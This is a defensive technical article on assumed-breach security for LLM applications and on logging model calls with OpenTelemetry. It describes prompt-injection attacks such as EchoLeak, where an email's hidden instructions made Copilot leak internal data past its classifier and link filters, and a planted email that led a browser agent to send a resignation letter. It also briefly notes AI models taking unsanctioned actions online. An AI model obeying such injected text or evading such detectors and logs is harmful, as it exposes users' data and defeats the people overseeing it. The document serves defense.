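# Assumed-breach security for AI systems: telemetry, detectors, canary tokens and tabletop exercises

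## What assumed breach means for a language-model application

Assumed breach is an approach to computer security in which the people who design and run a system assume that an attacker is already inside it or eventually will be. They still try to keep attackers out, but they also work out in advance what an intruder could reach, how anyone would notice, and who would do what in response.

Assumed-breach security began with office networks, and security teams now apply it to applications built on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. There it relies mainly on four practices. Operators keep telemetry, the records that a running system emits about what it does. They run detectors, programs that label an input, an output or a pattern of use as suspicious. They plant canary tokens, items with no legitimate use, such as a fake password, so that any use of one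 signals a breach. They also hold tabletop exercises, in which the people who would handle an incident talk through a scenario step by step. All four matter more than usual for LLM applications because of prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. No developer claims a complete fix for prompt injection, so developers have to plan for attacks that succeed.

### Zero trust

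Companies used to defend a network mainly at its edge. A firewall screened incoming traffic, and machines behind it accepted one another's requests with little further checking. Zero trust is the security strategy that drops this trust in internal requests. Microsoft (2020) gives it three guiding principles. "Verify explicitly" means authenticating on all available data, such as the user's identity, location and device health. "Use least privileged access" means giving each account only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task lasts. Under "assume breach", operators keep the "blast radius" (the damage that one compromised part can cause) small and divide up access so that an intruder cannot move on from the first machine. Microsoft's documentation also tells them to use analytics to gain visibility and detect threats.

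Microsoft published *Using Zero Trust principles to protect against sophisticated attacks like Solorigate* (2021) weeks after the discovery of Solorigate, a campaign in which intruders hid malicious code in SolarWinds software updates. Defenses at the edge of a network let in updates from a known supplier. Microsoft described zero trust as a move from implicit trust, which treats everything inside a corporate network as safe, to a model that assumes breach and checks every identity, device and resource.

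The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the vendor-neutral text, *Zero Trust Architecture*, in August 2020 as Special Publication 800-207. *Zero Trust Architecture* focuses on protecting resources (assets, services, workflows and accounts) instead of network segments, because defenders can no longer infer much about a machine's security from its network location. The security company Tripwire welcomed the publication as a neutral starting point at a time when some vendors were using "assume breach" and "zero trust" as buzzwords or claiming the terms for their own products.

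In an LLM application, the equivalent of a network's trusted interior is the prompt, all the text the model receives before it answers. A careless design treats anything that reaches the prompt as if the operator had put it there, much as older networks trusted whatever got past the firewall.

### The parts of a deployment

A company might give its staff an assistant that answers questions about their mail and files. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the application places before every conversation. When an employee types a question (the user input), the application searches the mailbox and file store and copies the best-matching passages into the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The application may also add memory, which consists of notes it saved from earlier sessions. It joins all of this into one text and sends it to the provider, the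 company that hosts the model, through an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns output.

The model may answer with a request to use a tool, such as a web search, a calendar or a command line. The application then runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again, perhaps dozens of times for one task. The final answer goes to an output channel such as a chat window, which may turn parts of it into live links and images.

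Different people can write to each of these parts. The developer controls the system prompt, and the employee controls the question. But anyone who can email the employee can add text that the search may retrieve, and anyone with a website can do the same for a web search. Memory can carry that text into later sessions. The customer can see what happens behind the provider's API only through the records the provider supplies.

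OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two terms from older software analysis to describe these attacks. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Course slides from UT Austin list an email, a web page, a proposed code change and a stale file among the sources, and the command line, the network and cloud services among the sinks. The slides allow for accidents as well as attackers at the source, which is sensible because a stale file can misdirect an agent without anyone intending it.

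### Prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile text. For example, a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its refund limits. In indirect prompt injection, the model reads the hostile text in a document, a web page or a tool result, so the attacker needs no access to the system. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's application that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model treats the line as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for the indirect kind, in which a third party misleads the model through content in the conversation.

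OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration against the company's own browser agent, a program that reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf. An email planted in the user's inbox instructed the agent to send the chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI found this attack using a second model, trained by reinforcement learning to try candidate attacks in a simulator and revise them. That model found strategies that the company's human testers had not.

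The comparison with SQL injection in David C's title explains why the problem is hard. Applications use SQL to query databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into an ordinary form field and the database runs it as a command. Developers know how to prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the application sends the command and the values separately and the database never interprets a value as a command. This works because databases handle commands and values as different things.

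An LLM has no enforceable boundary between trusted and untrusted text. It takes in both as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. A developer can put markers around the untrusted text, or train the model to rank the system prompt above everything else. Both measures help, but the markers are only more tokens, and the training only makes the right behaviour more likely. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), said that no reliable mechanism enforces a privilege boundary between system prompts, user queries and retrieved content (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026).

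David C therefore prefers to compare an LLM to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that can be tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges. Developers can normally repair a confused deputy. But David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable", says that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and advises developers to reduce its likelihood and impact.

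Model developers have said much the same. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A month earlier, in a report on browser use by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic called a 1% attack success rate a "meaningful risk" and said that no browser agent is immune. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* explains that fixed rules are placed outside the model because no detector catches every attempt.

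A 1% success rate is not small when an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.01, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. An attempt that failed once may fail again when repeated, which lowers the figure, but a real attacker also learns from failures, which raises it.

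Measured attack success rates have fallen since those statements. VentureBeat reported that an attacker that adapted to the model's behaviour succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 across 129 browser environments. For its successor, Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites figures from Anthropic's own system card of 3.7% without added safeguards and zero across 129 browser scenarios with them. The Decoder does not state whether the 3.7% counts attempts or scenarios, so the size of the drop is uncertain, though surely large.

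Zero in 129 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and attackers do not pick situations at random. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a related problem with tests in general. OpenAI's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, so the company trained a stronger automated attacker to keep finding weaknesses.

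Progress is also uneven across models. VentureBeat noted that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on OpenAI's robustness measure, below the 0.998 of the earlier GPT-5.4-thinking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported results from the testing company Gray Swan, in which attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A company that hosts its own open-weight model may be starting with a compromise rate like Nemotron's.

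None of this refutes David C's argument, which is about the missing boundary, not how often attacks currently succeed. But it does change the planning, because successful injections are now rare with the best models and safeguards, and an operator can reasonably expect to contain rare events.

### EchoLeak

Aim Security named a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the case from Aim's published account.

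The attacker in this case has no account at the victim's company and cannot query Copilot, but can email an employee. The email carries no malware and reads like ordinary business correspondence, but it contains instructions meant for the assistant. Nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot a question about work and the retrieval step copies the email into the prompt along with internal files. Copilot follows the email's instructions and puts sensitive details from those files in the URL of an external link in its answer. The program displaying the answer requests that URL automatically, which sends the data to the attacker's server without anyone clicking the link.

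Microsoft had defences at three points on this path. A classifier screened incoming text for injection attempts, a filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, and a browser policy allowed content to load only from approved domains. Aim's researchers got past all three. The classifier failed because the email did not resemble the attacks it could recognise, a weakness that later experiments on detectors measure more carefully. The browser policy failed because a service on one of the approved domains could forward the request to an outside address.

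Aim built a working demonstration and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began partial repairs in the spring and deployed the full fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it against customers.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 (critical) on the standard ten-point severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Both records describe a disclosure of information over the network that requires no privileges and no action by the user.

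Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to take data out of a production system. The people taking the data were researchers running a controlled test, so the case proves that the path existed but not how often criminals use such paths. Prompt injection still headed OWASP's list of the top ten risks for LLM applications in August 2026, even though incidents were limited (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). The case for assuming breach therefore rests less on the number of past victims than on the missing boundary inside the model and on demonstrations like EchoLeak.

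### What the posture requires

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who is allowed to issue refunds. Some callers will lie to the worker, and some of the lies will succeed, so the employer uses a payment system that caps the refund whatever the worker believes. Six requirements for an LLM application follow from EchoLeak, and they likewise assume that some deception will succeed. Most of them would have helped even though the classifier failed.

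Least privilege comes first because it limits how much a breach can expose. Copilot could read everything the employee could while it was processing a stranger's email. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to the level of the party whose text it is processing. A stranger cannot open the company's files, so under this rule an assistant reading a stranger's email could not open them either.

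Meta's "rule of two" is looser. It builds on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The rule allows an agent at most two of these in any session that does not require human approval. Copilot had all three. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Fogel finds both ideas useful for limiting the blast radius but warns that researchers have already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties.

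Both rules have drawbacks. Much of an office assistant's value comes from reading incoming mail alongside internal documents, and Reddy and Gujral concede that keeping the two apart makes Copilot less useful.

The second requirement is to limit outgoing data. An injected instruction to steal a file achieves little if the application can't send the file anywhere. OpenAI has built a check that looks for information from the conversation in any request bound for a third party. When the check finds some, ChatGPT either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation or blocks the request. Google restricts the addresses that Gemini may open or send information to, using fixed rules that no prompt can override. EchoLeak shows that a list of approved destinations doesn't protect data if a service on an approved domain will forward a request elsewhere. Whoever draws up the list therefore has to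 check what each service can do as well as who owns it.

Suppose next that the data has gone and the company wants to know what it lost. Someone must then find out which email entered the prompt, which files Copilot retrieved beside it, and what address the employee's program requested. Hence the third requirement, records good enough to reconstruct events. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the full input and output of the model, together with its tool use and API calls. Failed calls deserve attention too, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack and the early attempts leave errors behind. (OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry, defines fields for much of this.)

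Where activity is logged also matters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes Shadowleak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to Gmail. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all their repeated controlled tests. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the stolen data from there, so the customer's browser and office computers might hold no trace of the theft. The customer therefore depends on the provider's logs and has to arrange access to them before they are needed.

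Fourth, some of the alarms must not depend on the model. Copilot's answer gave the employee no sign that an outside email had shaped it, though the employee might have noticed what looked like a broken image. A model that has just followed an attacker's instructions cannot be relied on to report them. Screening the input with a separate classifier partly helps, but OpenAI writes that such systems do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A second language model acting as judge has some independence, but less than it may seem if it also reads the attacker's text. Canary tokens and fixed rules on outgoing requests are more independent. A decoy password, for example, triggers an alert when someone tries it, regardless of how any model processed the conversation.

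The fifth requirement is a way to revoke access. Only Microsoft could repair EchoLeak, and about four months passed between the report and the full fix. A customer who had learned of the flaw in February could have responded only by cutting Copilot off from mail or files. That requires a switch that someone on duty can find and has the authority to use. Fogel also recommends automatic stop mechanisms and credentials that expire quickly. If an access key expires after an hour, a thief can use it for at most an hour, even if nobody notices the theft.

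Last, the people who would respond to an incident need to have rehearsed. No single team has everything it needs to handle an LLM incident. Security staff know how to contain an intruder, developers know what the application can reach, and the provider holds part of the evidence. Infosecurity Magazine reported Fogel's view that safety and security teams need a joint response and that attacks can unfold in minutes or hours. Because that leaves little time to decide who may switch off a tool the whole company uses, a tabletop exercise settles such questions beforehand.

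### Does assuming breach excuse weak prevention?

A developer that says some attacks will always succeed lowers the standard by which others judge its product. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* makes this complaint about OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams. People can learn to recognise scams and companies can train their staff, but users cannot train the model, so OpenAI has to find the technical fix. In The Decoder's view, the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do. The complaint has some force, because OpenAI advises users of its browser agent to stay logged out where possible, read confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions, all of which leave part of the defence to the customer.

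The progress of 2026 strengthens the complaint. If developers had accepted an attack success rate of 31.5% and put their effort into logging, Opus 5 would not have reached 3.7%. Prevention lowered the rate, so a posture that drew money away from it would have done harm.

The complaint, however, misdescribes the principle. Zero trust combines "assume breach" with explicit verification and least privilege, which are both preventive. Google runs classifiers on incoming content and restricts outgoing links, and says it built each layer on the assumption that another could miss something. The best preventive result so far also relies on layers. The Decoder explains that Opus 5 reaches zero only with two added layers, one that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions before they run. The second layer is needed only when the first layer and the model have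 both failed, so it is an assumed-breach control that contributes to the headline figure for prevention.

Government advice is similar. In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions on the open internet, NCSC chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse called for strong safeguards from the outset, real-time oversight and clear response plans. He said that relying on detection alone after the fact "will not be enough".

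An outsider can often tell whether an operator is applying the principle sincerely or using it as an excuse by looking at what the operator has given up. Assuming a breach means removing permissions, blocking some links that users would like to click, and interrupting some tasks to ask for approval. An operator who says attacks are inevitable but has restricted nothing is using "assumed breach" as the buzzword that Tripwire complained about. David C takes the reasoning further and argues that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

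## OpenTelemetry's conventions: how a model call is recorded

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software a common way to produce telemetry and send it to whatever system will store it. It began in 2019 as a merger of two earlier projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that it graduated in May 2026 at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts it. Most of its users are engineers looking for slow or failing services. An investigator reconstructing an attack on an LLM application needs many of the same records, as well as some that engineers rarely want.

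### Traces, spans, metrics and events

A span is the record of one timed operation, such as a call to a model. It has a name, a start and end time, and a set of attributes, which are named fields such as the model requested. It also has its own ID, its trace's ID and usually the ID of its parent, the span that started it. Spans with the same trace ID form a trace, a tree of the recorded operations the application performed to answer one request.

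A metric combines many operations into one measurement, such as the number of tokens used per hour. An event is a log record with a name, a time and an agreed structure. It can include a trace ID, so an analyst who finds a suspicious event can look up the request behind it.

Applications don't produce any of this until a developer adds instrumentation, usually a library that wraps each call to the model and writes a span when the call returns. For OpenAI's Python client this takes one line of code, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), an article by the database company Greptime. The application then sends its spans to a Collector, a separate program that can filter and rename them, then forward them to a database or a security monitoring system.

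OpenTelemetry can carry any field name, so one team might store a model's name as `model` and another as `llm_name`. Its semantic conventions prevent this by listing agreed names and their meanings. As Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what an LLM call means.

### The generative-AI conventions

OpenTelemetry set up a working group for generative AI in April 2024. The group wanted libraries to record model names, token counts and response times in the same way. An early version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for Generative AI systems* covered only requests to LLMs, and the project encouraged developers to try it in "limited non-critical workloads".

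The scope then grew with almost every release, and Greptime lists the changes. Version 1.37 replaced a separate event for each chat message with three fields that hold the whole exchange. Version 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that applications use to connect models to outside tools and data. Version 1.40 added document retrieval, and version 1.41 distinguished agents that run inside the application from those that run elsewhere.

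In June 2026, version 1.42.0 of the core conventions moved all the generative-AI definitions to their own repository. Datadog explained that the working group can now make changes without waiting for the core release cycle. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, holds only a notice of the move. The new repository still had no official release on 21 August 2026, and Wang found the conventions marked "Development", which means that names and structures may still change. Ecosyste.ms' *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), an entry in an index of open-source projects, recorded 123 open issues in the repository in late May.

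The instability affects searches of these records. Version 1.37 also replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the old name misses records that use the new one. OpenTelemetry asks libraries that already used version 1.36 or earlier to keep using it by default, and to switch only when the user sets the environment variable `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN`. Two applications in the same company can therefore describe the same kind of call differently. The Collector gained a way to normalise generative-AI telemetry in May 2026, which should help. Greptime calls building on the conventions today "a reasonable bet" because the main concepts have settled. That seems right, provided the operator stores the version of the conventions with the records and tests its searches after each upgrade.

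### One request, span by span

Greptime's worked example is a support agent that looks up a customer's order. When the customer's question arrives, the application opens a span named `invoke_agent support-router`. Everything the agent does for this customer is recorded below that span in the tree. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's ID, name and version, so an investigator can check whether the request came before or after a change to the agent. The span's kind is `INTERNAL` if the agent runs inside the application and `CLIENT` if the application calls an agent on another company's servers, in which case some of the evidence is probably in that company's logs.

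The agent then calls the model, and this call produces a span named `chat gpt-4o` (GPT-4o is an older OpenAI model). The model reads 1,523 tokens, writes 42 and stops with the finish reason `tool_calls`. Its output is a request for the application to run a tool called `query-orders`, so the customer does not have an answer yet.

That tool sits on an MCP server, a separate program. The application sends the server a message with the method `tools/call` and the tool's name, and records a span for the request. By default, the server would start an unrelated trace that would be hard to match to the application's. To link them, the application puts a string called `traceparent` into the message's `_meta` field, in the format documented by the Model Context Protocol project. The string contains a version number, the 32-character trace ID, the 16-character ID of the application's span and a flag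 that shows whether the application is keeping the trace. The server copies the trace ID and makes its span a child of the application's. pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026) documents a software package that joins client and server spans in this way.

A server that ignores `traceparent` leaves a gap in the trace tree. A hostile server can also report false information about its own work, because nothing in the `traceparent` string is signed.

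Finally, the agent passes the tool's result to the model in a second `chat` call. The model reads 2,841 tokens, of which 1,523 come from the provider's cache, writes a 256-token answer and finishes with the reason `stop`. An analyst can estimate the size of the tool's result from these counts without reading any text. The input grew by 1,318 tokens, and the model's tool request accounts for about 42 of them, so the order lookup returned roughly 1,276 tokens. If the same lookup later returned 20,000 tokens, the increase should be investigated.

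The first model call and the tool call would leave records like these, with the IDs shortened:

| Span | Attribute | Example value | Requirement level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `chat gpt-4o` | `gen_ai.operation.name` | `chat` | Required |
| | `gen_ai.provider.name` | `openai` | Required |
| | `gen_ai.request.model` | `gpt-4o` | Conditionally required |
| | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `conv_5j66` | Conditionally required |
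| | `gen_ai.response.model` | `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | Recommended |
| | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | `1523` | Recommended |
| | `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | `42` | Recommended |
| | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | `["tool_calls"]` | Recommended |
| | `gen_ai.input.messages` | absent by default | Opt-in |
| `execute_tool query-orders` | `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | Required |
| | `gen_ai.tool.name` | `query-orders` | Recommended |
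| | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_mszu` | Recommended |
| | `mcp.method.name` | `tools/call` | Required for MCP |
| | `mcp.session.id` | `sess-abc` | Recommended for MCP |
| | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | absent by default | Opt-in |

Most of these levels come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. The two MCP levels come from *Mcp*, the documentation for Koog, a framework for building agents. A library must always record required attributes, and it must record conditionally required ones when their condition holds, for example when a conversation ID is available. It should normally record recommended attributes, and it records opt-in attributes only if the operator turns them on. The tool span here has MCP fields because MCP instrumentation adds them to an existing tool span instead of creating a duplicate.

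The conventions require very little, so a library can follow them and still leave out the token counts and the name of the model that answered. The provider's name may also be wrong. Many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a library may record `openai` for a call that went somewhere else. OpenTelemetry suggests using the server address and the requested and returned model names to identify the real system. A small difference between the two names is normal, as in the table, where the provider has added a release date. A completely different name could mean that a gateway between the application and the provider is redirecting requests.

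The conversation ID is useful because a trace usually covers one request, and an attacker may spread an attack over several requests. But OpenTelemetry requires the ID only when the library has it readily available. Developers who manage chat history in their own code have to add it themselves.

Tool arguments are the most serious omission from the default record. If someone hijacks an agent that can run commands on a server, the trace shows how many times the agent used its command tool, how long each use took and whether it failed, but not the commands themselves.

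### What to do with the text

Three attributes hold the text of a model call. `gen_ai.system_instructions` holds the system prompt, `gen_ai.input.messages` holds the chat history sent to the model, and `gen_ai.output.messages` holds the model's response. Each message has a role, such as user or tool, and one or more parts, which can be text, a request to use a tool, or a tool's result. If the developer sends the system prompt as part of the chat history, it goes into `gen_ai.input.messages`.

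A library can attach these attributes to the span or put them in a separate event. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an opt-in event that lets an operator store inputs and outputs independently of traces. Some programming languages do not support events yet.

OpenTelemetry leaves all three attributes off by default because the text is sensitive and often large, and because an operator may want different people to have access to user data and to operational data. Many libraries record text only when the operator sets the variable `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT` to true.

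Leaving text out protects users and avoids storage costs, but it deprives investigators of most of what they would look for. They cannot read the injected instruction, see whether the answer contained confidential data or search for other users who received the same hostile document. An operator who installs OpenTelemetry with its default settings will not have the full inputs and outputs that David C suggested logging, and may not find out until the first incident.

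Turning on text capture also puts sensitive data in the log. Users paste passwords into chat windows, retrieval copies contracts and personnel files into prompts, and tools sometimes return access keys. In many companies most engineers can read traces, so they can now read documents that they could not open in the original system. An intruder who reaches the log store can read all of this without attacking the assistant.

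Chat history makes this worse because an agent typically resends all of it with every call. Suppose an agent makes 30 model calls and the history grows by 1,000 tokens before each one. The log then contains 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 465,000 input tokens, although only 30,000 of them are new. A password in the first message appears in all 30 records, and anyone deleting it has to find every copy.

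A log of a successful prompt injection contains the injected instructions, which may work again if an analyst asks an AI assistant to summarise the log. This is a realistic worry because, according to Greptime, a 2026 report by Elastic, a company that sells search and monitoring software, found that 85% of organisations used some form of generative AI for observability. An assistant that reads these logs should have no way to send data out or change anything.

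An operator who decides to keep text can store it inline, on the span. This is the most convenient option for an analyst because the text appears next to the timings and tool calls. OpenTelemetry considers it best suited to cases where the volume is manageable and the storage meets any applicable privacy rules, such as testing before release. Monitoring systems also limit the size of a field, and libraries may have an option to shorten long messages. Shortening is a security risk because an injected instruction can appear late in a document, in the part that was removed.

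For production systems with sensitive data or a lot of telemetry, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the message text elsewhere and putting only a reference on the span. The developer supplies a function, called a hook, which receives the messages and the span from the library, uploads the messages to a separate store and writes their address on the span. That store can have its own access rules and deletion date, so an engineer fixing a slow response can see the timings without seeing the text, and an investigator with permission can open it.

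OpenTelemetry has not yet documented a common way to write the reference, so each company has to invent its own field. The text may also be deleted before anyone needs it. A company that deleted its prompts after 30 days would have had few left to search when EchoLeak became public, months after its discovery. Operators therefore need a retention period long enough for late discoveries and a way to suspend deletion as soon as they suspect an incident.

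Redaction works with either kind of storage. The hook can change the messages as well as upload them, and a library that also writes text to the span should write the changed version. This lets a developer remove secrets before any text leaves the application. The Collector can also remove them, but only after they have been sent over the network to another machine.

Automatic redaction finds secrets with a regular format, such as card numbers and many access keys. It is likely to miss a password that someone spells out in a sentence. It can also destroy evidence. If stolen data leaves in a web address, as it did in EchoLeak, a rule that deletes the whole address also deletes the name of the attacker's server. One compromise is to replace each secret with a keyed hash, a short code computed from the secret and a private key. The same secret always gives the same code, so an analyst can follow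 a secret from one record to another without seeing it. The key is necessary because an intruder could otherwise hash a list of common passwords and look for matches.

Operators can handle different kinds of text differently. Arguments to tools that send data or run commands are usually short and show what an attack did, so they are worth keeping for every call, after redaction. Full prompts and answers are longer and more private, so for most production systems it makes sense to store them by reference, limit who can read them, and log each access.

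### What an analyst has to add

The tables for model, agent and tool spans have no field for the person who made the request, even among the opt-in fields. The conversation ID identifies a chat, and the agent ID identifies a program. OpenTelemetry has general user fields elsewhere in its conventions, but developers have to choose to add them and do so consistently. Recording whose permissions the agent was using is also useful, because an agent that reads files with its own service account may open files that the user could not, and a record of the user alone would not show this.

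Context-scoped attributes, which Datadog described and OpenTelemetry merged into its specification in June 2026, should make such fields easier to add. A developer attaches a field such as a user ID once, at the start of a request, and every span, metric and log record produced within that scope inherits it. Language libraries still have to implement the feature. Attaching a user ID to metrics also calls for care, because metrics become expensive when one field has thousands of possible values.

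The origin of retrieved text is harder to record. The conventions define a retrieval span with an identifier for the data source and an opt-in list of documents. Each document in the list should have an ID and a relevance score, but the conventions don't call for recording its author, how it arrived or whether anyone trusts it. For MCP, OpenTelemetry also defines `mcp.resource.uri`, which holds the address of a resource such as a file or a database table. An investigator can learn from these fields that document 456 entered the prompt, but can find out that it was an email from a stranger only if the company's mail system still has the message.

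If the application pastes a retrieved email into the same message as the employee's question, the log shows one block of text under the role "user", and an analyst has to guess where the question ends and the email begins. A developer can avoid this by recording each passage separately, with its document ID and a source label, before joining the passages.

The conventions have no dedicated place for the verdict of a guardrail, meaning a detector or fixed rule that checks inputs, outputs or actions. The closest match is the `gen_ai.evaluation.result` event, which holds an evaluation's name, a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail" and an explanation. OpenTelemetry designed it for quality, accuracy "or other characteristics", so an operator can use it for an injection detector. But it lacks fields for the detector's version, the threshold in force and, most importantly, whether the application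 blocked the request or only recorded the result. The tool span also has no field to show whether a person approved an action. If the guardrail's verdict is missing, an investigator cannot tell whether the detector missed an attack or flagged it and nobody acted.

The conventions also don't provide proof that logs are unaltered. The application writes its own telemetry, so an intruder who controls the application can stop the records or send false ones. Sending each record quickly to a separate system, where the application can add records but not change or delete them, protects everything written before the intruder took control.

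A hash chain can reveal changes made to log records after they were written. The log system computes a hash for each record as hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ), where rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ means joining the two and H is a cryptographic hash function. Changing an old record changes its hash and every hash after it. An intruder with full control of the log could recompute the whole chain, so the operator should regularly copy the latest hash to a place the intruder can't reach. The chain can't show whether a record was true when the application wrote it.

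The Collector also needs protection. Datadog reported a batch of issues, filed on 22 June 2026, that cover resource exhaustion, excessive memory use and injection in several Collector components. It advised anyone whose Collector can receive untrusted data to review them. This advice applies to LLM applications that record message content, because they routinely send text written by strangers through the Collector.

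### Sampling and uninstrumented applications

Storing every trace is expensive, so many operators keep only a sample. In head sampling, the library decides whether to keep a trace when the request begins. OpenTelemetry asks libraries to provide the operation, provider, requested model and server address in time for the sampling rule to use them. The rule cannot use the token counts, finish reason or any errors, because they do not exist yet.

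If an operator keeps a random 5% of traces, a theft that takes a single request goes unrecorded 95% of the time. If an attacker needs 20 attempts, each in its own trace, the operator will keep at least one of those traces with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The operator will therefore probably have evidence of the attempts, but probably not a record of the one that succeeded.

Tail sampling is better for security. The Collector applies its sampling rules after a trace is complete, so an operator can keep every trace that contains an error or uses a particular tool. This uses more memory, and the operator still has to know what to look for. The trace of an injection like EchoLeak could have no errors and an ordinary finish reason. A rule that keeps every trace in which an agent both read outside content and used a tool that can send data would catch more attacks than a rule about errors,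 though at some companies it would keep most of the traffic.

The stored text can be complete even when traces are sampled, because OpenTelemetry asks libraries to call the upload hook whether or not they keep the span. But the reference to the text is on the span, so if the operator discards the span, nobody can find the text from the trace. The hook should therefore save the trace ID and conversation ID with the text.

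Metrics also survive, because libraries record them separately from traces. The main ones for model calls are the duration of each operation and the number of tokens it used. Libraries sort token counts into ranges whose boundaries are powers of four, from 1 to 67,108,864. A request can therefore grow from 5,000 to 15,000 tokens and stay in the same range, although the running total will rise. Metrics can show that an application used three times its normal number of tokens one night, but an analyst needs traces to find out who was responsible.

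Sampling rules cannot recover activity that was never recorded. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* describes instrumentation as fragmented, with some agent frameworks building it in and others relying on outside tools. Automatic instrumentation often misses tools that developers write themselves, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans for those tools by hand. A company's traces also don't show when an employee pastes company data into a public chatbot. Nor do they show what an agent does on a provider's servers, as in Shadowleak, unless the provider shares its records.

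One partial remedy is to observe programs from outside. OpenTelemetry (2026) announced version 1.0.0 of a tool that uses eBPF, a feature of the Linux kernel, to produce telemetry from running applications without changes to their source code. A company can use it for old or neglected applications on its own Linux machines, but not on a provider's machines. It also can't add facts the application never had, such as which sentence in a prompt came from a stranger.

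Instrumentation can also stop working without anyone noticing, for example when a developer upgrades a library, a field changes its name, or an intruder switches off the exporter. In *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal*, OpenTelemetry notes that an empty dashboard looks the same whether nothing happened or the system stopped reporting. An operator can tell the difference by sending a harmless test request through the application every few minutes and alerting when its trace doesn't arrive.

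## Elastic's generative-AI fields: getting records into a SIEM and writing rules

A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects logs from many sources, searches them and raises alerts. Security teams already use one to watch office computers and cloud accounts, so it is the natural place to send the records of an LLM application. Elastic sells a SIEM and publishes its field names and many of its detection rules, which makes it a convenient example. However, its documentation is a vendor's account of its own product and is not evidence of how many attacks the product catches.

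### From the model call to the alert

If a company's assistant uses a model on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models from several developers, the records can come from the application, through OpenTelemetry, or from Bedrock. Elastic's *Amazon Bedrock* lists three streams from Bedrock: invocation logs with the model's inputs and outputs, runtime metrics such as token counts, and guardrail metrics. The invocation logs cover every Bedrock call in the company's Amazon account, including calls from applications that nobody instrumented. They don't show what an application did with an answer, such as where a tool sent data, so an investigator also needs the application's records.

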